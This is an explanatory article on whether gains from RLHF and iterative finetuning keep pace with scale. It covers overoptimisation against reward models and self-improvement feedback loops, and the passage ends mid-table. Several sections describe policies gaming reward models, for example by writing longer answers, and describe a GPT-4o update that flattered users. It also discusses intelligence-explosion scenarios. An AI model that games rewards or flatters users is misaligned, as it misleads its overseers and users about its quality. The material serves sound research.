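# Do the gains from iterative finetuning and RLHF keep up with scale?

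## What returns to scale means in training

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. They then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, until it answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing a document. Much of this later training now uses the model's own answers, with people, programs or other models judging which ones are good.

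Economists use the term returns to scale for how much more a process produces when its inputs increase. In finetuning, the inputs are computing power, human judgments, training steps, repeated cycles of training, and the size of the starting model. The output is a measure of the model's quality. More input usually helps, but how quickly the gains shrink has to be measured. That rate is central to a bigger dispute about whether a better model makes the next improvement easier, so that AI progress could feed on itself.

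### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 2.3 if the model gave it one tenth.

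A model that predicts internet text well may still be a poor assistant. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the training rewards capturing the statistics of language, while the user wants something done. Often nobody can write down what the user wants as a formula. The paper's example is a request for something funny. Developers therefore usually begin with supervised finetuning, in which they collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them.

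Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes next. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks. It gives every answer a number, and in the standard recipe the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer:

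P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A leads by 1 point, people are expected to choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88 percent. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This stage needs no human judgments, so the method is affordable, and a limited number of human comparisons can guide a very large number of training steps.

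It also makes the method fragile. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to limited feedback gives inaccurate scores to answers unlike those it has seen. Developers therefore use the KL divergence to track how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is now than under the starting model. Suppose the starting model chooses between two answers at even odds. If training shifts the odds to 90:10, the KL divergence is 0.37; at 99:1 it is 0.64; and if the policy always gives the same answer it is 0.69, the maximum for this example. It can grow much larger with whole paragraphs of text. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalise departures from the starting model. Researchers also use it to measure how much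 optimisation has taken place, which makes it one of the inputs against which they plot gains.

Where a task has a checkable answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, a program can replace the reward model. In a 2026 comment on LessWrong, the machine-learning researcher who posts as beren described the usual order of work. Developers first put great effort into midtraining, a stage of training on curated data after most of pretraining, to raise the success rate on some skill from zero to 10 or 20 percent. Reinforcement learning then raises it to about 90 percent, or as high as the checker's errors allow. The finished model writes new material for its successor's midtraining. These are one practitioner's round numbers, but it is hard to speak of a single return on training when the stages do different jobs and each model helps train the next.

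A round is a full cycle of generating data, judging it and training on it. Developers can run rounds of RLHF with new human comparisons, or rounds of self-training, in which they finetune a model on answers that it or its predecessor wrote.

### The shapes a return can take

Returns are positive if more input gives more output. They are linear if doubling the input doubles the output, sublinear if output less than doubles, and superlinear if it more than doubles. Elasticity is the percentage change in output for a one percent change in input. Returns are sublinear when elasticity is below 1, linear when it equals 1, and superlinear when it is above 1.

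The table shows the output of four simple curves as the input grows from 1 to 10,000 in tenfold steps. Each curve gives one unit of output for one unit of input. With x as the input, the formulas are 1 + log₁₀ x, x^0.3, x, and 10,001x² / (x² + 10,000), an S-curve that levels off just above 10,000.

| Input | Logarithm | Power law, exponent 0.3 | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
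| 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 99 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 7.9 | 1,000 | 9,902 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 15.8 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Elasticity | 0.43, falling to 0.09 | 0.3 throughout | 1 throughout | 2, falling to almost 0 |

The logarithm and the power law are both sublinear, but returns diminish more slowly on the power law. Each tenfold increase in input adds one unit of output on the logarithm and doubles the output on the power law. On the last step, 9,000 extra units of input add one unit of output on the logarithm and almost eight on the power law. Neither curve has a ceiling, so output keeps growing as long as input does.

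Charts of AI progress partly hide diminishing returns, because researchers usually plot the input on an axis where each mark is ten times the one before. A logarithm is a straight line on such a chart, so it looks like steady progress. Progress may in fact be steady over time if spending keeps multiplying. A laboratory that raises its compute tenfold every two years will get the same gain every two years from a logarithmic process.

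The S-curve's output rises 5,000-fold as its input goes from 1 to 100, which is superlinear, but only doubles as the input goes from 100 to 10,000. Someone who measured only the two ends would get an elasticity of exactly 1 and might conclude that the process was linear, although it is very steep at the bottom and nearly flat at the top. A skill that climbs from zero to 15 percent and then to 90 percent, as in beren's description, may well follow such a curve, and whether its returns look superlinear then depends on where the measurement starts.

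### The unit of output

The shape of the curve can depend on the unit of output. Suppose that a model gets half its answers right, and that each tenfold increase in compute halves its error rate. Its accuracy rises from 50 to 75 to 87.5 to 93.75 percent. In percentage points, the gains shrink from 25 to 12.5 to 6.25 and seem to be dying out as accuracy nears its ceiling of 100 percent. In the logarithm of the error rate, every step is the same size, so the curve is logarithmic in compute. The average number of answers per mistake doubles at each step, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, which is a power law and nearly matches the power-law column of the table.

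At the bottom of the scale, the distortion is reversed. A model whose accuracy doubles with each step, from 6.25 to 12.5 to 25 to 50 percent, seems to accelerate when progress is measured in percentage points. Converting reward scores to win rates also distorts progress. If each step of training adds 1 point of reward, and the reward model is accurate, the policy's win rate against its original self rises from 50 percent to 73, 88 and 95, so steady gains in reward appear as shrinking gains in win rate.

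The right unit depends on what the model is for. Accuracy may be a reasonable choice for someone who wants single questions answered. The error rate matters more for long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the whole result. If each step of a task succeeds independently with 99 percent probability, a model can complete about 10 steps before its chance of a flawless run drops below 90 percent. At 99.9 percent, less than one percentage point higher, it can complete about 105, roughly ten times as many.

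That is a real gain, but it does not make returns linear. If each halving of the error rate takes ten times the compute, then cutting errors to a tenth, which lets a model handle tasks ten times as long, takes about 2,100 times the compute. For returns to be superlinear, a task's value would have to rise faster than the cube of its length. That may be true of some tasks, but training curves can't establish it because it is a claim about the economics of long tasks.

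### Runs, rounds and feedback

The question of whether the gains from finetuning keep up with scale can mean three things. The first is how much the next unit of compute, human feedback or optimisation adds within a single run. The second is whether each round of training gains as much as the previous one on the same budget. The third is whether there is a feedback loop, in which a better model makes the next improvement easier because it writes better training data, judges answers more reliably or does some of the research.

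These questions can have different answers. A laboratory might run three rounds on equal budgets and gain 10 points each time. The gains are constant from round to round, but within each run the curve may flatten sharply, with most of the 10 points arriving in the first tenth of the steps. The feedback between rounds may also be zero, if each gain came from a fresh batch of human comparisons and would have been just as large without the earlier rounds.

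Conversely, shrinking gains of 10, 6 and 3.6 points might hide strong feedback, if the model was getting better at producing its own training data but the remaining problems were getting harder even faster. Or there might be few questions left on the test that the model could still get wrong.

Developers ask about runs and rounds because they have to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on labels, compute or another round. Interest in feedback is older and has more to do with safety. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. He called this an intelligence explosion. If it happens slowly, researchers can test a safety method on one generation of models and correct it before the next, but if it happens fast, they may get no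 chance to learn by trial and error which methods work.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned Good's argument into a quantitative question. He asked how much additional intelligence a system gets back when it uses its intelligence to acquire more computing power or better algorithms, and what happens when it reinvests that gain. He called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment."

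His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In AI, k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If the first improvement has size 1 and k is 0.6, the second has size 0.6, the third 0.36, and so on, and the total approaches a limit of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If k is 1.2, the improvements grow from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44, and their total reaches 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty, and keeps growing without limit.

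Improvement sustains itself only when k reaches 1, but values just below 1 can still produce large gains. At k = 0.9, the total improvement approaches 10 times the first one, and at k = 0.99 it approaches 100 times.

The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged with a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. Yudkowsky notes that if prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. If a round in AI means training a new model for months, the gains will take years to compound even with k well above 1.

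Yudkowsky said he was not arguing from the analogy, and he laid out three positions without presenting any as established. In the "fizzle", k is below 1. On this view, most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for a linear gain, so an amount of work w returns only log(w), and reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly any more. (With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence goes from 6.908 to 6.915 and stays there.) In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In the "explosion", k is far above 1. The argument for it is that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in thinking, and that a machine could improve its own hardware and basic algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains.

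The fizzle argument is weaker than the formula makes it look. The sequence settles so quickly because it tracks only one investment and the successive returns from reinvesting it. A system that keeps working at a rate equal to the logarithm of everything it has accumulated grows slightly faster than linearly. In this model, logarithmic returns on reinvestment rule out an explosion but allow progress to continue indefinitely.

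Much of the later discussion treats growth as all or nothing. LessWrong's reference page *Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts a system that improves in linear steps with one that improves its ability to improve and gets exponentially more from each step. This omits the cases between k = 0 and k = 1, where a system gets better at improving itself but its steps still shrink. It also treats k as constant. The post *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* instead describes an S-curve in which AI systems are at first too weak to help much with AI research, then return more than one unit of intelligence for each unit put in, and finally reach a point where the remaining improvements are too hard to find. In that case k rises above 1 and later falls below it again, so it is useful to know where current models are on that curve. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from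 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, also treats the strength of the feedback as the quantity to estimate.

### A prediction from 2022

Yudkowsky reasoned from evolution, economic history and computer science because there were no self-improving language models to measure when he wrote. By the end of 2022 there was some work to examine. TW123's *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022), a list on LessWrong, included a paper from Google and Stanford that finetuned a model on its own written-out reasoning, another from Google and the University of Illinois that kept only the answers on which a majority of the model's attempts agreed, and one from Anthropic that used a model's judgments in place of human feedback.

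On the same day, 30 December, beren published *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* (2022), which asked what such results implied about k. The best evidence then available came from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute and data used in pretraining. All the proposed laws were strongly sublinear power laws. With a plausible exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes a million times the compute. From this beren inferred that k was below 1 and that a rapid takeoff through scaling alone was unlikely. This inference uses the return within a training run to judge the strength of feedback between models, which is a separate quantity. As beren acknowledged, nobody knew how much a lower loss would improve a model's ability to obtain more compute. A model might also cross a capability threshold that allowed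 a stronger form of self-improvement.

The exponents of the scaling laws had stayed almost constant over many orders of magnitude. If self-improvement behaved the same way, researchers could measure k in small, harmless models and extrapolate to dangerous ones. But nearly all the known laws described pretraining. Work on laws for reinforcement learning and RLHF was at an early stage, and beren knew of none for self-play, in which a system learns by competing against copies of itself.

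In iterated finetuning, a developer has a model generate answers, finetunes it on the good ones, and can repeat the process any number of times. When writing the post, beren knew of no work that had measured the returns per iteration. beren guessed, with 65 percent confidence, that they generally diminish, though "there could be clever ways around this".

That is a modest level of confidence, and the guess is only about rounds. It could be right even if k were above 1 by some other route, such as models writing better training code. Testing it requires several rounds on equal budgets, scored on a measure where the models can still improve, and a record of what people or outside data contributed to each round.

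## More optimisation against a fixed reward model

The simplest of these curves to measure comes from a single run, in which the developer holds the human comparisons and reward model fixed while training the policy for longer. In most such experiments, the policy's reward-model score keeps climbing, while the true quality of its answers rises, flattens and eventually falls. Researchers call the stretch after quality peaks "overoptimisation".

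### A stand-in for human judgment

Finding the peak requires grading the policy repeatedly during training, and human graders cost too much for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using the gold scores at this stage only to grade the result.

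They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning (RL). In best-of-n selection, the policy doesn't change. It generates n answers to a prompt, and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. The KL divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. RL changes the policy step by step, and the KL divergence has to be measured during training.

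With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

RL: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model's score is zero by definition. The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it accurately predicted the scores they later measured with up to 60,000. The RL formula is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't hold at the start of training. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

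### Where the peak lies

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, where the score is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper labels a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the score is b times d.

Gao and colleagues plotted the coefficients but printed no values, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gives this:

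| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 6 answers by proxy reward achieves three quarters of the largest possible gain, and choosing from 147 achieves all of it. Choosing from 24 million gives answers no better than a single random one, although their proxy scores are far higher.

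If a = 1 and b = 0.4 for RL, the score peaks at 1.79, where d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and the KL divergence is about 20. The first unit of KL divergence adds 1.00 to the score, and the next 19 add 0.79. The score then declines slowly, returning to zero at a KL divergence of about 148.

RL needs much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert puts the difference at about tenfold. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing two methods, though a good one within either. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL, and RL reaches the higher peak.

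### Why the gain grows as a square root

Part of the diminishing return would remain even if the reward model were perfect. Suppose the quality of the starting model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the whole curve up by m points takes a KL divergence of m²/2, so the gain is the square root of twice the KL. A KL of 0.5 gives a gain of one point, 2 gives two points and 8 gives four. Small improvements require little KL because the model already gives slightly better answers quite often. Much better answers are rare, so making them common requires a large change in the probabilities.

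*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the square root as an upper limit on the true improvement from best-of-n, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of limit to RL. The second paper lowers the limit by the amount the proxy overestimates true quality, which is how its theory explains the later dip.

The elasticity of the gain with respect to KL therefore starts at about one half and falls. But developers spend compute on samples and training steps, and KL grows at very different rates with each. In best-of-n, it grows only as the logarithm of n. Even with a perfect judge, doubling the gain takes four times the KL, which can mean sampling 147 answers instead of 6, and doubling it again then takes 24 million.

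In the RL runs of Gao and colleagues, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. With a perfect reward model and a bell-shaped spread of quality, the gain would then be about linear in steps. This is the closest that training on fixed feedback comes to a proportional return, but errors in the reward model make it fall short early in training. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, one percent more steps adds 0.6 percent to the gain at d = 1 and nothing when the gain is at its peak.

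### Why the gain later falls

Random error in the reward model would slow progress without reversing it. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does, then half of every point gained on the proxy is real. The policy wastes the other half on answers that merely got lucky scores, but quality still rises for as long as the score does. (This holds if both quality and noise follow bell curves.)

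Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse in the region where optimisation pushes the policy. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and keep doing so for answers far longer than any that people rated. They link the coefficient a to the first kind of error and b to the second. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately, but it fits the finding that b shrinks as the reward model gets larger.

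One of their test prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", scored by a proxy with 12 million parameters. The best of 10 answers by proxy score is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is about potholes, and its gold score is back up to 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

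Optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, which derives four ways quality can change under methods that select among a model's answers: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The rise and fall is therefore an empirical pattern in the reward models people have actually trained.

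The experiment with a gold model probably understates overoptimisation, because the gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human preferences and the proxies resemble it in design. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues note that their method gives only a lower bound, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

In a well-known case with real users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model agree with almost anything, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the training reward included a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which outweighed the other rewards. The new version did well on benchmarks and testers in live trials preferred it, but a few expert testers said it felt off.

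The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. In the 2022 experiments, it worked like early stopping. The policy stopped at a smaller KL, but its gold score at any given KL was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that periodically replaces the starting model, from which the penalty measures distance, with the current policy. This method gave higher gold scores at the same KL than a fixed penalty did, and also beat a penalty that weakened over time. So the curve of gold score against KL for a given reward model can change with the training method.

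### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. A setting, β, controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to that model. One might expect DPO to avoid overoptimisation, since there is no reward model to exploit.

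Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, which controls how far the policy can move from the starting model. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model increased. When β allowed the policy to move far, it often performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, and training on the rest made it worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little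 or no decline.

The RL formula from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the RL formula. The evidence that win rates peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which compares pairs of answers in the dataset. Many different policies satisfy those comparisons equally well, including some that give more probability to answers nobody has rated. The policies also learned to use length as a shortcut, especially the smaller models. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline.

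### More answers and more prompts

Another way to use more compute is to have the policy write several answers to each prompt at every training step. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied the number of answers from 1 to 16. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models. Most of the runs started from the same finetuned model with 9 billion parameters (9B). The reward models had learned from human preferences and from right-or-wrong labels on mathematics and code. The team measured quality with standard benchmarks instead of a gold model. The table gives average scores, in percent, on five of these benchmarks for models trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm.

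| Reward model | Answers per prompt | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 50.7 | – |
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 1.6 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 2.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 2.8 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 2.9 |

Quadrupling the number of answers raised the gain by less than half with the smaller reward model, an elasticity of roughly 0.3, and by almost nothing with the larger one. The biggest improvement usually came between 1 and 4 answers. On a test of general chat quality, 16 answers did clearly worse than fewer. Using the larger reward model raised the average more than adding answers did, but even then RLHF added less than three points in total. The elasticities are rough because they are based on small differences between a handful of runs.

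Longer training helped just as little. The reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 prompts, but scores on mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then barely changed. Hou and colleagues got a much larger improvement by using the reward models to pick the best of several answers. This suggests a weakness in the training method as well as in the reward model, because the trained policy did not learn to give answers as good as those the reward models could select.

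In a bigger test, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an original million (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, NeurIPS 2025). The smaller of their two models, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 on their main test set both with the original prompts and with all six million. Its performance peaked around step 3,500 and then declined.

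Adding prompts does not add human feedback, because the same reward model grades all the answers. On about 90 percent of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answer above the reference answer, even though the reference was supposed to be at least as good as anything the policy would write. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references. The higher the score, the more often the policy had exploited the reward model. They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10 percent of the new prompts. This helped, but performance fell again when they raised the share to 20 or 50 percent.

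*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a case with no plateau. Its runs used 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts with a reward model, and the win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 34.8 to 46.4 to 61.2 percent. The first extra 2,000 prompts added 11.6 points and the next 2,000 added 14.8, but the runs also took 15, 30 and 60 training iterations, and the gain per extra iteration fell from 0.77 to 0.49 points. Because prompts and iterations increased together, the design can't separate their effects. The runs are also small beside ByteDance's, which used millions of prompts, and may be too early on the curve to show a plateau.

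### Larger models on either side

A larger reward model raises the peak and moves it to a higher KL. In the RL runs of Gao and colleagues, a hardly changed with the proxy's size, while b fell by about the same amount each time the size was multiplied by a given factor. Because the position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b, a small drop in b allows much more optimisation before the peak. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. They found no equally clean law for the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap by treating feedback and KL jointly.

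*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters using the same RLHF recipe. The largest gave the best chat scores. Compared with the smallest, it also raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3 percent, but changed code results by less than 1 percent. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers.

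Enlarging the policy, by contrast, reduced the gain from optimisation in two studies. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Hou and colleagues tested a wider range of policy sizes. With a 32B reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

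Some of that difference could come from measuring gains in percentage points, since a stronger model has fewer errors left to correct. The 9B policy started at about 32 percent on those tests, so training removed roughly 6.5 percent of its errors. For 1.9 points to be the same proportion, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 71 percent, well beyond most models of 2024, so the return probably did shrink. But the experiment held the reward model fixed while the policy grew larger than it, so it can't show what happens when a developer enlarges both together or collects new comparisons of the stronger policy's answers. Hou and colleagues also didn't train a policy with rewards for single steps of reasoning, although such rewards had helped their reward models pick correct answers in mathematics.

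*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the widest recent measurement. Its judges are language models that compare two stories and write a verdict, either immediately or after some reasoning. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

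Across 16 runs with judges that gave immediate verdicts, the policy's rating rose by about 136 points for each doubling of the judge's size and 176 for each doubling of the policy's size. Those leads correspond to win rates of 69 and 73 percent. The larger policies' higher ratings are consistent with the earlier findings, because the rating measures how good the final policy is, while Hou and colleagues measured how much it had improved.

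The peak still appears in these runs, but here its timing depends on the policy's size. With a 4B judge that reasoned first, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. From step 320 to 460, the 4B policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. In the 2022 experiment, the larger policy moved less per step, so its peak came no earlier. The two results conflict, and neither is conclusive, because the 2026 experiment had only one run per setting and the 2022 experiment tested only two policy sizes.

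Even the gold ratings may not be fully reliable. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best-rated policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different judge compare the policies trained with the two types of judge, and it agreed with the gold judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

### Rewards that are harder to fool

How soon test scores peak depends on how answers are graded. Shen and colleagues compared three kinds of reward in their ByteDance runs. On tasks graded by an ordinary reward model, or by a generative one without a known correct answer, test scores improved until about step 2,100 and then declined. When a generative reward model could compare each answer with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. When a program checked the result, for example by running the code, scores improved throughout training.

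The final recipe therefore starts with programming and mathematics tasks, whose rewards are harder to exploit, and adds general prompts later, so that the policy learns as much as it can before it begins to exploit the weaker rewards. Together with the filtered prompts, this raised the larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 35.4 overall on the harder test set and from 64.4 to 67.6 in a human evaluation. The recipe delays the decline and improved scores at a scale where five million extra prompts had not.

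Rubrics, or checklists that a model uses to grade an answer item by item, fall between a learned preference and a program as a source of reward. With rubrics too, the gold score peaks and then falls as training continues. In the medical runs of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), it reached 31.2 percent around step 240 and then slipped, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. In the science runs, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both use the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores must come from the judge rather than the checklist. A gap appeared with a 7B policy and persisted at 14B and 32B.

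## More human feedback and larger reward models

If a reward model's errors decide where a training run peaks, a more accurate reward model should raise the peak. A developer can get one by collecting more human comparisons, by training a larger network on them, or by choosing more carefully what to ask people. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, which is how far the developer lets the policy move from the starting model. The gain in true quality then grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. (This K has nothing to do with the multiplication factor k.)

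### Why comparisons run into a logarithm

If the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve and a developer keeps the best of N random answers, that answer lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean when N is 10, 2.5 when N is 100, 3.2 when N is 1,000, and 3.9 when N is 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before because excellent answers are rare. For large N, the best answer lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The amount of human feedback limits how many answers a developer can search this way, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers.

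The MIT model turns this into a theorem. It has a large stock of possible answers whose qualities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. People compare M pairs, which the developer picks without knowing anything about their quality, and the policy then chooses an answer that suits the prompt. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

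σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit in K is the familiar square root: even with a perfect reward model, the gain is at most σ√(2K). The limit in M is new, and it comes from counting. The labels carry no information about answers outside the compared pairs, so choosing one of those yields only average quality. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the lead of the best compared answer that suits the prompt (or zero, if none beats the mean). For any positive number t, the exponential of tZ is at most 1 plus the sum of the exponentials for all the compared answers that suit the prompt. On average there are at most 2pM of these, and for a bell curve each exponential averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of the whole expression is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

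gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The best choice of t makes the right-hand side equal to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

This step uses the true quality of every compared answer. The logarithm comes from how few answers people have looked at, so it would remain even if they gave exact scores instead of only saying which answer is better.

A developer can get close to the maximum by taking about √(2M) answers and having people compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking of the answers. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, so for large M and K this achieves at least 1/√2, or 71 percent, of the maximum. If people sometimes pick the worse answer, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win works as well in the long run.

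The formula also shows how far to optimise for a given amount of data. K should grow as ln(pM), because a smaller K leaves some of the information unused and a larger one adds nothing. In best-of-n selection the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so the number of answers to choose from should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ten times the comparisons justify ten times the samples, which adds about 2.3 units of KL. The rule is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, which needs far more KL for the same improvement.

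In the theory, going past this point wastes effort but doesn't make answers worse, because the reward model in the proof is the best possible estimate given the comparisons. Its score equals true quality on average, and it lacks the errors that make quality fall in real runs.

### Testing the law with 300,000 comparisons

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site, generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired the answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on anywhere from 600 comparisons (from two prompts) to all 300,000. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

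They fitted four curves to ten proxies of the smallest size. The table shows how much each curve grows, with its value at 600 comparisons set to 1, and how well it fitted. R² is the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for. The last row of comparisons is an extrapolation, a thousand times beyond the data.

| Comparisons | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
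| 6,000 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 10 | 100 |
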